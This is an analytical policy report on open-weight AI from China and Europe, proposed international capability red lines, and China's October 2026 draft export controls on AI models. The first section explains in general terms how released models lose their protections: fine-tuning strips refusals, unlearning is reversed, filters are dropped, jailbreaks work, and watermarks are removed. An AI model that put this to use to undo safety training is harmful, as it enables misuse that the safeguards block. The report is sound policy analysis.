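# State-backed open-weight AI in China and Europe and the prospects for international capability limits

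## Capability prohibitions and why open release complicates them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify such a model. Well-known examples are the Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models are called Qwen, and those from the French company Mistral. The Chinese government encourages companies to publish weights, and the French government has championed Mistral.

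Scientists, campaigners and some political leaders have been pressing for international rules against AI systems with particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Such rules are hard to reconcile with open release, because a company can withhold a dangerous ability from its customers while the model stays on its own servers, but mostly cannot once it publishes the weights.

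### What a developer gives up by publishing

Much commercial AI is offered as a hosted service. The company keeps the weights, and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. Because every request passes through machines it controls, the company can screen requests, keep records, and close the accounts of abusers.

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can also turn the model off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The suspension lasted several weeks, according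 to Fortune (2026).

An order of that kind would not work on a published model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier scientific report as saying that once weights are available for download, nobody can roll back all the existing copies. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. That view is somewhat more persuasive because the paper was written by staff at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its own weights.

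Open release removes most safeguards against misuse, as well as the ability to recall a model. Almost the only protection left is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and this can be undone by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can be enough, and that even ordinary, harmless data can weaken the refusals by accident. Researchers have also tried to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, but fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods of this kind. Developers can also screen prompts and answers with filters outside the model, but people who run the software themselves can leave the filters out. Not everyone who wants to misuse a model needs the skill to do this, because one competent team can strip the safeguards and put the altered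 copy online for everyone else.

After an open release, the developer also cannot see what people do with the model, whereas a hosted provider can notice a pattern of abuse and trace it to an account. Researchers are working on watermarks and fingerprints that would survive in downloaded copies, but a determined user can remove these too.

The contrast between open and closed models is easy to exaggerate. Even heavily protected closed models are vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its refusals), as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges. Running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Tse and colleagues accordingly think that the danger from frontier open models, those near the highest capability reached so far, comes mainly from well-resourced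 actors. But open models still can't be recalled once released. When a hosted provider finds a flaw, it can fix the model for everybody at once, whereas an open developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it.

There are still good reasons to publish model weights. Outside researchers can examine an open model directly instead of taking the company's word for its properties. Organisations can run it on their own premises without sending sensitive data to anyone, security teams can adapt it for defence, and countries with no frontier laboratory can fit it to their own languages. A rule against publication would prevent these benefits, which is one reason the debate over such rules concerns more than a few companies' business models.

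### Prohibiting a use and prohibiting a capability

In AI policy, a red line is an internationally agreed limit that no AI system, developer or state may cross. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a September 2025 appeal to governments, distinguishes limits on how people may use AI from limits on what AI systems can do.

A use prohibition limits how people may use AI. Social scoring, the ranking of citizens by their behaviour, is a standard example. The European Union's AI Act bans it, and all 193 UNESCO member states have adopted a recommendation against it. An official who uses a language model to rank citizens breaks such a rule, but the model is still lawful, and so is publishing it.

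A capability prohibition forbids building, keeping or releasing a system that can do a specified dangerous thing, even if its owner means no harm or promises never to use the ability. One of the organisers' examples is a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

Open weights make a use prohibition harder to enforce because nobody monitors the users, but releasing the weights does not put the developer in breach. Under a capability prohibition, the release itself can be a breach if the model has a prohibited capability.

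Some proposals depend on both what a model can do and how it is used. The organisers list a possible ban on deploying AI that both exceeds human experts at persuasion and is used to manipulate large populations. Under that wording, a developer who only published a very persuasive model would presumably not break the ban until someone else misused it. Small drafting differences therefore matter a great deal to anyone who publishes weights.

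### Training, possession and release

The activity a prohibition forbids matters as much as the capability it names. For self-replicating systems, the organisers' example would forbid both development and deployment. For systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction, it mentions only deployment, and for AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, it mentions "uncontrolled release". A rule can thus apply when a company trains a model, for as long as anyone possesses it, or when the company makes it available to others.

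A ban on training models with a forbidden ability applies equally to open and closed developers, because neither may create the weights, whatever they plan to do with them. The hard part is technical, because a developer has to avoid an ability that may emerge unintentionally and then show that it is absent. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* calls on developers to demonstrate through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross its red lines.

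One way to comply is to filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, an approach that O'Brien and colleagues develop for open-weight models. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of recent studies, filtered models resist malicious fine-tuning far better than models that developers patch after training, and perform just as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information while the model is running, for instance through a search tool. Nobody has yet established which training material produces which ability, either. That is probably a bigger obstacle to filtering out hacking ability than knowledge of particular pathogens, because hacking relies on mostly the same skills as ordinary programming.

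Irreversibility causes the most trouble for bans on possession. Suppose that regulators conclude, a year after a model's release, that it crosses a red line, perhaps because someone has found a better way to draw out the prohibited capability. If the model is closed, the laboratory can delete the weights or lock them away under inspection. If it is open, deleting the developer's own copies achieves very little, because everyone who downloaded the file is also in breach and there is no complete list of those people. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope could take the files down, but copies would remain on private machines. For a model found unacceptable after release, the strongest remedy Tse and colleagues offer is "ecosystem-level responses". A ban on possession can work for open models that do not exist yet, but it has little effect on those already in circulation.

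A ban on release divides closed and open developers most sharply, because release means something different for each. When a closed laboratory releases a model, it sells access. The weights may contain the dangerous ability, but the company can train the model to refuse, vet its customers and monitor their use, and then argue that the ability never reaches the public. Laboratories' existing policies already leave room for this argument. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, requires a halt to development above a critical level of cyber-offence capability only until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. When an open developer releases a model, it hands over everything in the weights, including whatever a skilled team could extract later by fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge an open model by that worst case and treat it as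 crossing a given danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

Open developers object mainly because a limit that a closed laboratory can meet by restricting access may amount to a ban on publishing for a company that releases its weights. The ban would also take effect early, while closed competitors could still sell models with the same capabilities.

The strength of the complaint depends on the ability. If a developer can filter the ability out of the training data, the limit is a nuisance, but the developer can still release the model. If the ability is already easy to obtain elsewhere, release adds little risk, and a rule based on added risk would allow it. The complaint is strongest for abilities that a model gains along with skills everyone wants it to have, above all writing software.

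Staged release gives defenders time, but it still ends in publication, so it cannot satisfy a rule that forbids releasing a capability at all. When Z.ai launched its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, it cited the danger of misuse and let vetted security partners test the model first. It then broadened access, and published the full weights only when its safety evaluations and preparations were complete. Z.ai has endorsed the principle of a prohibition on paper. The framework it co-wrote puts models that cross a red line in a "red zone" and suspends their release.

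### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris and The Future Society, manage the Global Call. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in California, is also an organiser. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the appeal at a high-level United Nations meeting on 22 September 2025, according to the launch release (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025).

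By mid-2026 more than 300 people had signed it and more than 90 organisations supported it. The individual signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, and prominent Chinese academics such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have also signed. Former presidents and ministers have signed, but no government has.

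The signatories want governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with the limits in operation and robustly enforced. The campaign does not endorse any specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its organisers say that an eventual treaty should contain a clear list of prohibitions, means of verification that auditors can check, and an independent oversight body. However, the last step in their timetable, due by the end of 2026, was only a UN General Assembly resolution inviting treaty negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them.

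As of early December 2026, there is no international agreement on red lines for AI. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse some initial ones at the AI summit in India in February. After the summit, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) warned that AI governance was drifting into a void. The organisers had also hoped that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, would produce a document setting out clear and verifiable limits. Two months after that meeting, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for governments to agree on such limits, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

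The closest governments have come to backing a capability prohibition was on 21 September 2026, when leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states falls well short of prohibiting a capability, and the United States, China and France were not among the initial signatories. The next day, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

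France hosted the next attempt. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories include Mistral and Hugging Face, the main Western host of open models, but not the United States or China. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, the Global Call's co-organiser, complained that it was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

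Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That target is well past the Global Call's deadline. States dispute even the UN's role as a forum for discussion. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* reports that on 25 November a committee approved a draft resolution on the matter by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected.

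Governments have been more willing to agree to testing and incident reporting than to any capability prohibition, and the countries that matter most for open models have held back from even some of the milder texts. In Webster's reading, Beijing wants both openness and control but has not decided how to balance them. It is unclear whether states with a policy of open release would accept a limit that stopped their own companies from publishing certain models. If the limits bound only Western developers, it is also unclear whether the strongest open models would go unpublished or be released elsewhere.

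## How open models became national policy in China

Whether Beijing would accept a limit that stopped some Chinese models from being published depends partly on how much it wants them published, and why. Chinese official texts have favoured openness in AI since 2017. But the companies that release the models had their own reasons for doing so, and much of the state support they get is also available to laboratories that keep their models closed.

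### The official texts

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out a national AI strategy in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. One of the plan's four basic principles is "open-source and open". Under this principle, the plan calls for companies, universities and research institutes to share their work and innovate jointly, and for results to pass between civilian and military projects.

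"Open source" then meant shared software, platforms and research. It can't have meant downloadable language models, because the Google paper that led to them had only just appeared, as Webster points out. The Chinese government had promoted open source for years, partly to depend less on American suppliers. In the early 2000s it funded Red Flag Linux, an operating system meant to replace Microsoft Windows, according to *Two Loops* (2026), Luong's paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress.

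The most detailed text on open-source AI came eight years after the plan, on 26 August 2025, when the State Council (2025) released its opinions on "AI Plus", a programme for using AI across the economy. Its point on open source encourages universities to count open-source work in "student course credit certification and faculty achievement recognition". It also offers companies, universities and research institutes support in "exploring inclusive and efficient new models for open-source applications", and calls for projects with international influence. A separate passage on global cooperation calls for AI technologies to be "open-source and accessible" and for help to developing countries in building their own AI. Because the open-source point only encourages and supports open-source work, a company can keep its best model closed without breaching it.

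The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 followed in March 2026. The 5 March draft explicitly supported open-source AI communities, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China's 15th Five-Year Plan Embeds AI Across Its Entire Economy*, which cites Reuters. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that the legislature adopted the plan a week later, with a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other technologies.

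Chinese AI policy had supported open source for almost nine years before the 15th Five-Year Plan, and Luong traces the same emphasis on open development through the five-year plan of 2021. Some coverage nevertheless treated this support as new. Agent Hue (2026) wrote in *China Unveils Five-Year Plan for AI Dominance* that the plan made open-source AI a flagship strategy against the United States "for the first time", which is wrong if this means that open source was new to Chinese AI policy. The plan was, however, the first since the present kind of AI became popular and since the United States restricted chip exports, as DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes. Its drafters were therefore the first who could have had today's open-weight models in mind.

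The plan is also more restrained than the headlines suggested. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called its tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given Chinese companies' success with open-source strategies. One of the plan's core principles is "ensuring both development and security", as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping attended Shanghai's World AI Conference in person for the first time. In his address (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026), he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", but said nothing else about open source. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported that he vowed to challenge American dominance by releasing open models, but the published text contains no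 such vow. His next point in the speech was that governments should prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control". Nine days earlier, he had called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026).

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, had expected a stronger endorsement of open models if Beijing were fully committed to them, because they are China's best selling point abroad. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), Sheehan reads Xi's line on openness as a restatement of existing policy and notes that China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative contains a very similar one. He was more struck by the end of the speech, where Xi quoted an ancient saying about wise men adapting to change and then called for better measures "to forestall loss of control". Sheehan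 concedes that he may be over-reading the quotation, but he thinks it suggests that Beijing will keep its current approach only while circumstances stay the same. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that she thinks Beijing is not ready to give up open source, but she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

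### Who chose openness

Official encouragement came before the releases but may not have caused them. In Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* (2025), Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, argues that companies probably chose openness themselves, to catch up with American leaders and win as many users as possible quickly. He says AI was a fringe issue for the government until DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, after which officials adopted a strategy that was already working. That March, the state's economic planning agency announced it wanted to develop a system of open-source models.

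The evidence mostly favours Lambert on open models, although "fringe" is too strong a word for AI as a whole, which had its own State Council plan in 2017. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford University's AI institute and its DigiChina project, finds that the company succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most prominent defenders of closed models, began publishing the weights of its flagship models in June 2025 under pressure from successful open rivals.

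Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi models, also reversed its position. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, as saying in March 2024 that open-sourcing a leading model would very likely be irrational, and that laggards might do it. By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, and Yang described the decision as a mixture of technical belief and market tactics, which does not suggest that he was carrying out a state plan.

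Chinese open models already outnumbered closed ones in 2023, two years before the AI Plus opinions, according to Luong's analysis of a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. The number of open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025.

Luong emphasises the state's role more. In this view, the government knew that China was a latecomer short of computing power, and it sought to spread AI widely without depending on foreign products. Open models met both needs, because companies can adapt them without paying licence fees. Luong observes that state funding and policy support "correspond with" the rapid growth in releases, but this is only a correlation. Luong also leaves open whether China's approach reflects preference or necessity.

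The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Companies mostly led the move to open models until early 2025, and the state has since been building an industrial policy on their choice. The later stage matters more for international limits, because a government that has planned its industry around open models has more to lose by restricting them than one that merely tolerated their release.

### The two feedback loops

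Luong describes this industrial strategy as a pair of feedback loops, the first of which is digital. A Chinese laboratory publishes a model under a permissive licence, and developers around the world download it, adapt it and post their own versions. Rival Chinese laboratories also build on it, which saves them much of the cost of training from scratch. DeepSeek, for instance, made one of its smaller reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen. Better models then attract more users and adaptations. New companies also build their reputations this way, which helps them hire and raise money.

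The second loop involves factories, logistics and robots. Because open models are cheap and adaptable, a manufacturer can fine-tune a small one for a single task, such as checking products for defects. Running the model generates data about production lines that can't be collected from the internet. The manufacturer uses this data to improve the model, then applies it to harder tasks, which produce richer data. Luong gives the example of a factory in Guangdong that used high-definition cameras and AI to improve its quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20 per cent, and the factory saves more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

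Small models connect the loops, since the digital loop produces a growing stock of base models that firms fine-tune for industrial work on modest hardware. Luong concludes that American chip controls, which target the training of the largest models, have little effect on the second loop.

The case for the first loop is stronger, because anyone can inspect the models that developers have built on Qwen. The Guangdong factory improved its own inspection system, but nothing in the example shows that the factory's data reached the laboratories that publish base models. Luong also reports evidence that complicates the argument. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data was still "fragmented and scattered". Microsoft estimated that 16.3 per cent of people in China were using AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3 per cent in the United States, although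 its coverage of China was weaker.

If the loops work as Luong describes, a narrow capability prohibition would leave most of the second loop unaffected, because a small model trained to spot faulty parts will not help anyone make a pathogen. The prohibition could affect the first loop more, because that loop relies on laboratories regularly publishing strong general models for others to build on.

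### What the state contributes

Chinese governments support the AI industry, but relatively little of the money is tied to open release. Provincial authorities offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50 per cent of the cloud computing costs of training a model, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, Luong reports, although data centres in those regions were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. The state also pays part of what customers spend on using models.

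Open models have an advantage in government procurement because official bodies want to keep their data in-house. At least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems by March 2025, according to a report cited by Meinhardt and colleagues. The AI Plus opinions include a promise to make full use of government funding and procurement, but it covers AI in general, not open models specifically.

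State entities have invested in Z.ai, as have the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent. The governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each spent millions specifically on open-source AI. Lambert notes that Beijing's city plan encourages large open-source base models and cloud platforms to host them. But Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that support for open-weight development has come mainly through a favourable environment, including trained engineers and computing infrastructure, and much less through direct subsidies to developers.

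Public recognition requires almost nothing of the state and helps a company a good deal. Li Qiang's invitation to Liang is one example. According to Sheehan, people throughout the Chinese system use Xi's words to win regulatory fights and grant applications, so even one clause about open source in a speech has practical value. Attention from top leaders can also bring constraints. Meinhardt and colleagues mention reports that some DeepSeek executives have faced travel restrictions.

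The state's most important contribution may be allowing Chinese companies to publish weights. Webster argues that the government has the power to stop them, by law or by other means. It let DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 be released, so officials evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. "State-backed" is therefore a fair description if it means that Chinese governments subsidise the industry, buy its products and approve of its openness, but misleading if it suggests that officials commissioned the leading models or ordered their release.

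### What a capability prohibition would threaten

A common explanation for why Chinese companies publish their models' weights is that they are short of chips. Training a model takes a fixed number of chips for some weeks, but answering users' requests takes chips every day, and more as the number of users grows. When a company publishes its weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware. Zheng (2026) reports in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* that American export controls still limit how fast Chinese companies can expand their services.

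Kotasthane and colleagues reject this as the main explanation. Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese company and also publishes the most, while smaller companies with fewer chips have often tried to charge for access first. They add that Chinese cloud providers have spare capacity and that older chips handle most requests well enough. This argument works for Alibaba but is weaker for DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have no large cloud of their own. Spare capacity in a remote province doesn't necessarily help a start-up with a sudden rush of users. A ban on release would be serious for companies like these. Even if the rule let them keep a prohibited model on their own servers, they might struggle to serve enough customers to pay for it.

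Foreign adoption of open models matters most to companies that sell other products alongside them. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that open source drives demand for AI and for the computing that runs it, which Alibaba's cloud business sells. Singapore's national AI programme has chosen Alibaba's Qwen as the base for its main language model, and Meinhardt and colleagues think that such decisions may bring Alibaba cloud customers from across Southeast Asia. They also warn that nobody yet knows how profitable the approach will be. A ban on models that help people make biological weapons would cost this business almost nothing, because ordinary customers have no use for that ability. A limit on hacking ability would cost it much more, because it would also reduce the programming skill that customers want.

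Wide adoption can also make one country's technical choices the default elsewhere. DeepSeek helped make it standard for leading models to activate only part of a large model for each request and to work through intermediate steps before answering. Luong warns that if developers everywhere start from Chinese base models, China will shape the architecture, data formats and security characteristics of AI systems far beyond its borders. A capability limit that bound all countries would do little to reduce this influence, since Chinese models could remain the usual starting point below the limit. Beijing would probably care more about who wrote the tests used to decide whether a model exceeds it.

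Chinese leaders advertise influence in developing countries more than any other motive. In his speech, Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years and celebrated the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which began with 29 member countries. The open models support a message that China shares its technology while the United States withholds it. Schaefer, more bluntly, sees a rare opportunity to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning Chinese AI products from chips to applications. Sheehan suspects that China will follow through less than it did on its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, because government revenue is drying up.

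Given this motive, what a ban covers would matter more than how strict it is. Xi objects to countries that place their own security above that of others. A ban on building certain systems anywhere, including in American laboratories, would be compatible with that objection. A ban only on publishing models would not be, because developing countries would lose free access to the strongest models while American companies went on selling similar abilities to customers they approved. However, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's forum on the speech that as Chinese models catch up, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share the worries of people such as the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

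The last motive is to push down American prices. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the pieces of text providers charge for), against $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the two models scored the same on a widely used index of ability. An American company that has to match such prices has less to spend on its next model. It is uncertain whether Beijing intends this. Webster raises it only as a possibility, and competition among Chinese companies would lower prices anyway. A ban on open release would undermine this motive more than the others, because closed laboratories would then face no competition from free models in the part of the market where they charge most.

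So a ban that covered building as well as release would threaten Chinese interests less than a ban on release alone, and a limit on biological weapons capabilities would threaten them less than a limit on hacking. Beijing may also restrict open models on its own. Meinhardt and colleagues think it could do so quickly after a major accident or security threat. Kotasthane and colleagues expect gradual restrictions from about late 2028, once a few large companies dominate the Chinese market, foreign customers find it costly to switch away from Chinese models, and other countries' open models are enough to keep American prices down. They also cite a July 2026 Financial Times report that regulators led by the Ministry of Commerce were consulting companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance on whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese weights freely.

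## China's draft export controls on AI models, October 2026

The consultations led to a public draft on 16 October 2026. It would add the largest AI models to China's export catalogue, the official list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Chinese companies could still publish those models' weights, but each new release would need a licence. The draft is the most detailed evidence so far of which AI capabilities Beijing is willing to control and how far it is willing to restrict open release.

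### From private talks to Announcement No. 48

Between early June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai on whether to limit foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, relies on three unnamed people familiar with the talks. Two of them said that the talks covered both closed and more open models, and that any limits might apply only to future models. One said that officials had also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the national security law. It was unclear whether or when any limits would take effect.

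The same report described a tiered scheme for open models that Chinese legal experts, not the ministry, proposed at a roundtable in May. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Under the proposal, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technologies would go through a security review. Developers could not publish the most sensitive frontier models, or could release them only inside China. Reuters presented the scheme as a hint of what the government might do because it could not learn how the ministry's own restrictions would work.

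By 22 July the talks had widened to include semiconductor companies, and the ministry's proposals covered training data and chip designs, according to a Financial Times report that TechRepublic summarises in *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

Two events seem to have pushed officials towards controls. The first was the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos. Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply worried that the model could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. The second was the sale of Manus, a start-up that had developed an AI agent in China. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, then agreed to be bought by the American company Meta for at least $2 billion. China's planning agency blocked the deal in April 2026, and Manus confirmed in August that it was off. In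 *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Nanfengchuang, Rong (荣, 2026) treats the Manus case as an important cause of the new controls.

Officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that the AI entries had changed over several months and that the published version reflected many of the companies' requests. The account has an obvious interest in making the process look friendly to business, but the lenient terms for open release suggest that officials did listen to the companies.

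On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the draft as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment. On 28 October the ministry's pages showed neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue, according to the explainer site behind Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). The ministries could change any of the terms before adopting a final text, but the announcement required companies, from the day of publication, to register before exporting any technology on the draft list.

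### What the draft would prohibit and restrict

The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. A prohibited technology may not leave China under any circumstances, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its translation of the 2025 catalogue. Companies can apply for a licence to export a restricted technology.

The prohibited AI entries include technology for the "AI-driven" generation and mutation of malicious code, meaning systems that write malware and keep altering it. A ministry spokesperson justified this entry on the day of publication in CCTV News's (央视新闻) *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The spokesperson said that attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure, defence systems and core government systems, and that non-state groups that obtained it could endanger both China's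 security and everyone else's.

The draft would also prohibit the export of large models that a company has trained on China's "core data" and then offers as a service. Core data is the most tightly protected class of information in Chinese data law. The ban applies regardless of model size, so it targets secret material the model may have absorbed rather than the model's capabilities. Another entry would prohibit the export of high-performance AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) made mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

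The restricted list includes AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, the use of AI to find security flaws in software. The spokesperson did not explain why this is only restricted while malware generation is prohibited. A likely reason is that both defenders and attackers need to find flaws, whereas malware that keeps rewriting itself has few uses outside attacks. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data, are also restricted, regardless of size.

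Accounts differ on whether the draft itself contains the thresholds for the largest models. Saillofest (2026), in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA*, wrote on the day of publication that it did not, and took the figures from Bloomberg. The main text of the announcement indeed has no thresholds, but Annex 1, a separate file attached to it, does. Token Runner goes through the annex entry by entry and quotes its Chinese wording. Entry 266504X restricts a model that meets any one of three tests:

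- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers in its weights;
- its capability has reached a "globally leading" level, which a note in the annex defines as a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Both Rong and Yuyuan Tantian report the same three tests.

The compute threshold is ten times the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Training compute and parameter counts are only rough guides to what a model can do, but a company knows both before it releases the model. The ranking test covers strong models that are smaller or trained with less compute. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the parameter threshold, but Rong places it in the world's top ten.

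A threshold based on rankings suits a government that wants to know whenever one of its companies is about to export a model close to the world's best. It would work poorly as an international red line, because the model in eleventh place may be just as dangerous as the one in tenth. If models keep improving, next year's eleventh could also be more dangerous than this year's first. People could also disagree about which rankings count as "mainstream public evaluations".

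The thresholds for agents come closer to describing ability. According to Rong, an agent system is restricted if it can break a task into at least 20 steps with 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of them. It is also restricted if it can coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools 90 per cent of the time, provided it also meets some further standards for speed and consistency. Another set of criteria covers systems that make decisions within 200 milliseconds, control ten or more units and beat 90 per cent of people at standard strategy games. Rong thinks these criteria target military technology but might also cover the engines behind AI players in commercial video games.

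An agent could be tested against these capability thresholds, but they measure competence rather than danger. An agent that books travel with 200 tools would be restricted, while a less versatile one that was good at breaking into power stations might fall outside the agent entry, though the entries on malware and vulnerability discovery might still cover it. Only those two entries name abilities that someone might want to ban everywhere because of the harm they could do. The spokesperson mentioned cyberattacks but not biological weapons when explaining the AI entries. The draft does prohibit exports of some pathogen technology, but it lists this as laboratory know-how in the biomedical section.

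### How the draft treats open release

The draft controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes. This includes most of the best-known Chinese open-weight models. In the journalist Rong's reading of the rules, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed two trillion parameters, but their open versions are exempt, as is DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Rong reads Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as also above the threshold, but not exempt because it is closed. Token Runner could not confirm which companies' models the list would cover, and the ministry has named none.

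New open releases would also need a licence if the model meets one of the three tests, because publishing its weights would count as exporting a restricted technology. But the spokesperson promised "automatic licences and other facilitation measures" for releasing AI technology as open source, with the aim of letting companies export more or less as soon as they file. Officials grant an automatic licence on filing, without deciding the case on its merits. Moonshot would therefore need a licence for the successor to Kimi K3, but could expect to get it at once.

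This is far more lenient than the legal experts' scheme. The draft offers even the largest open models something like the experts' lowest tier, a simple filing. The ministry's description of automatic licensing includes nothing like the security review they wanted for more advanced technologies. Their top tier banned public release of the most sensitive frontier models, but the draft would do so only for open models that fall under one of the prohibited entries.

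Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license a Chinese technology for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control, as Manus would have. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. Publishing a model's weights under an open licence seems to count as licensing for use abroad, because the licence lets people everywhere use the model.

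The registration form fits a sale better than an open release. The main details the ministry requires are the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. An open model has no particular recipient or destination, and usually no price. The list does not include safety test results, so a company could complete its registration without telling the ministry whether the model can write malware.

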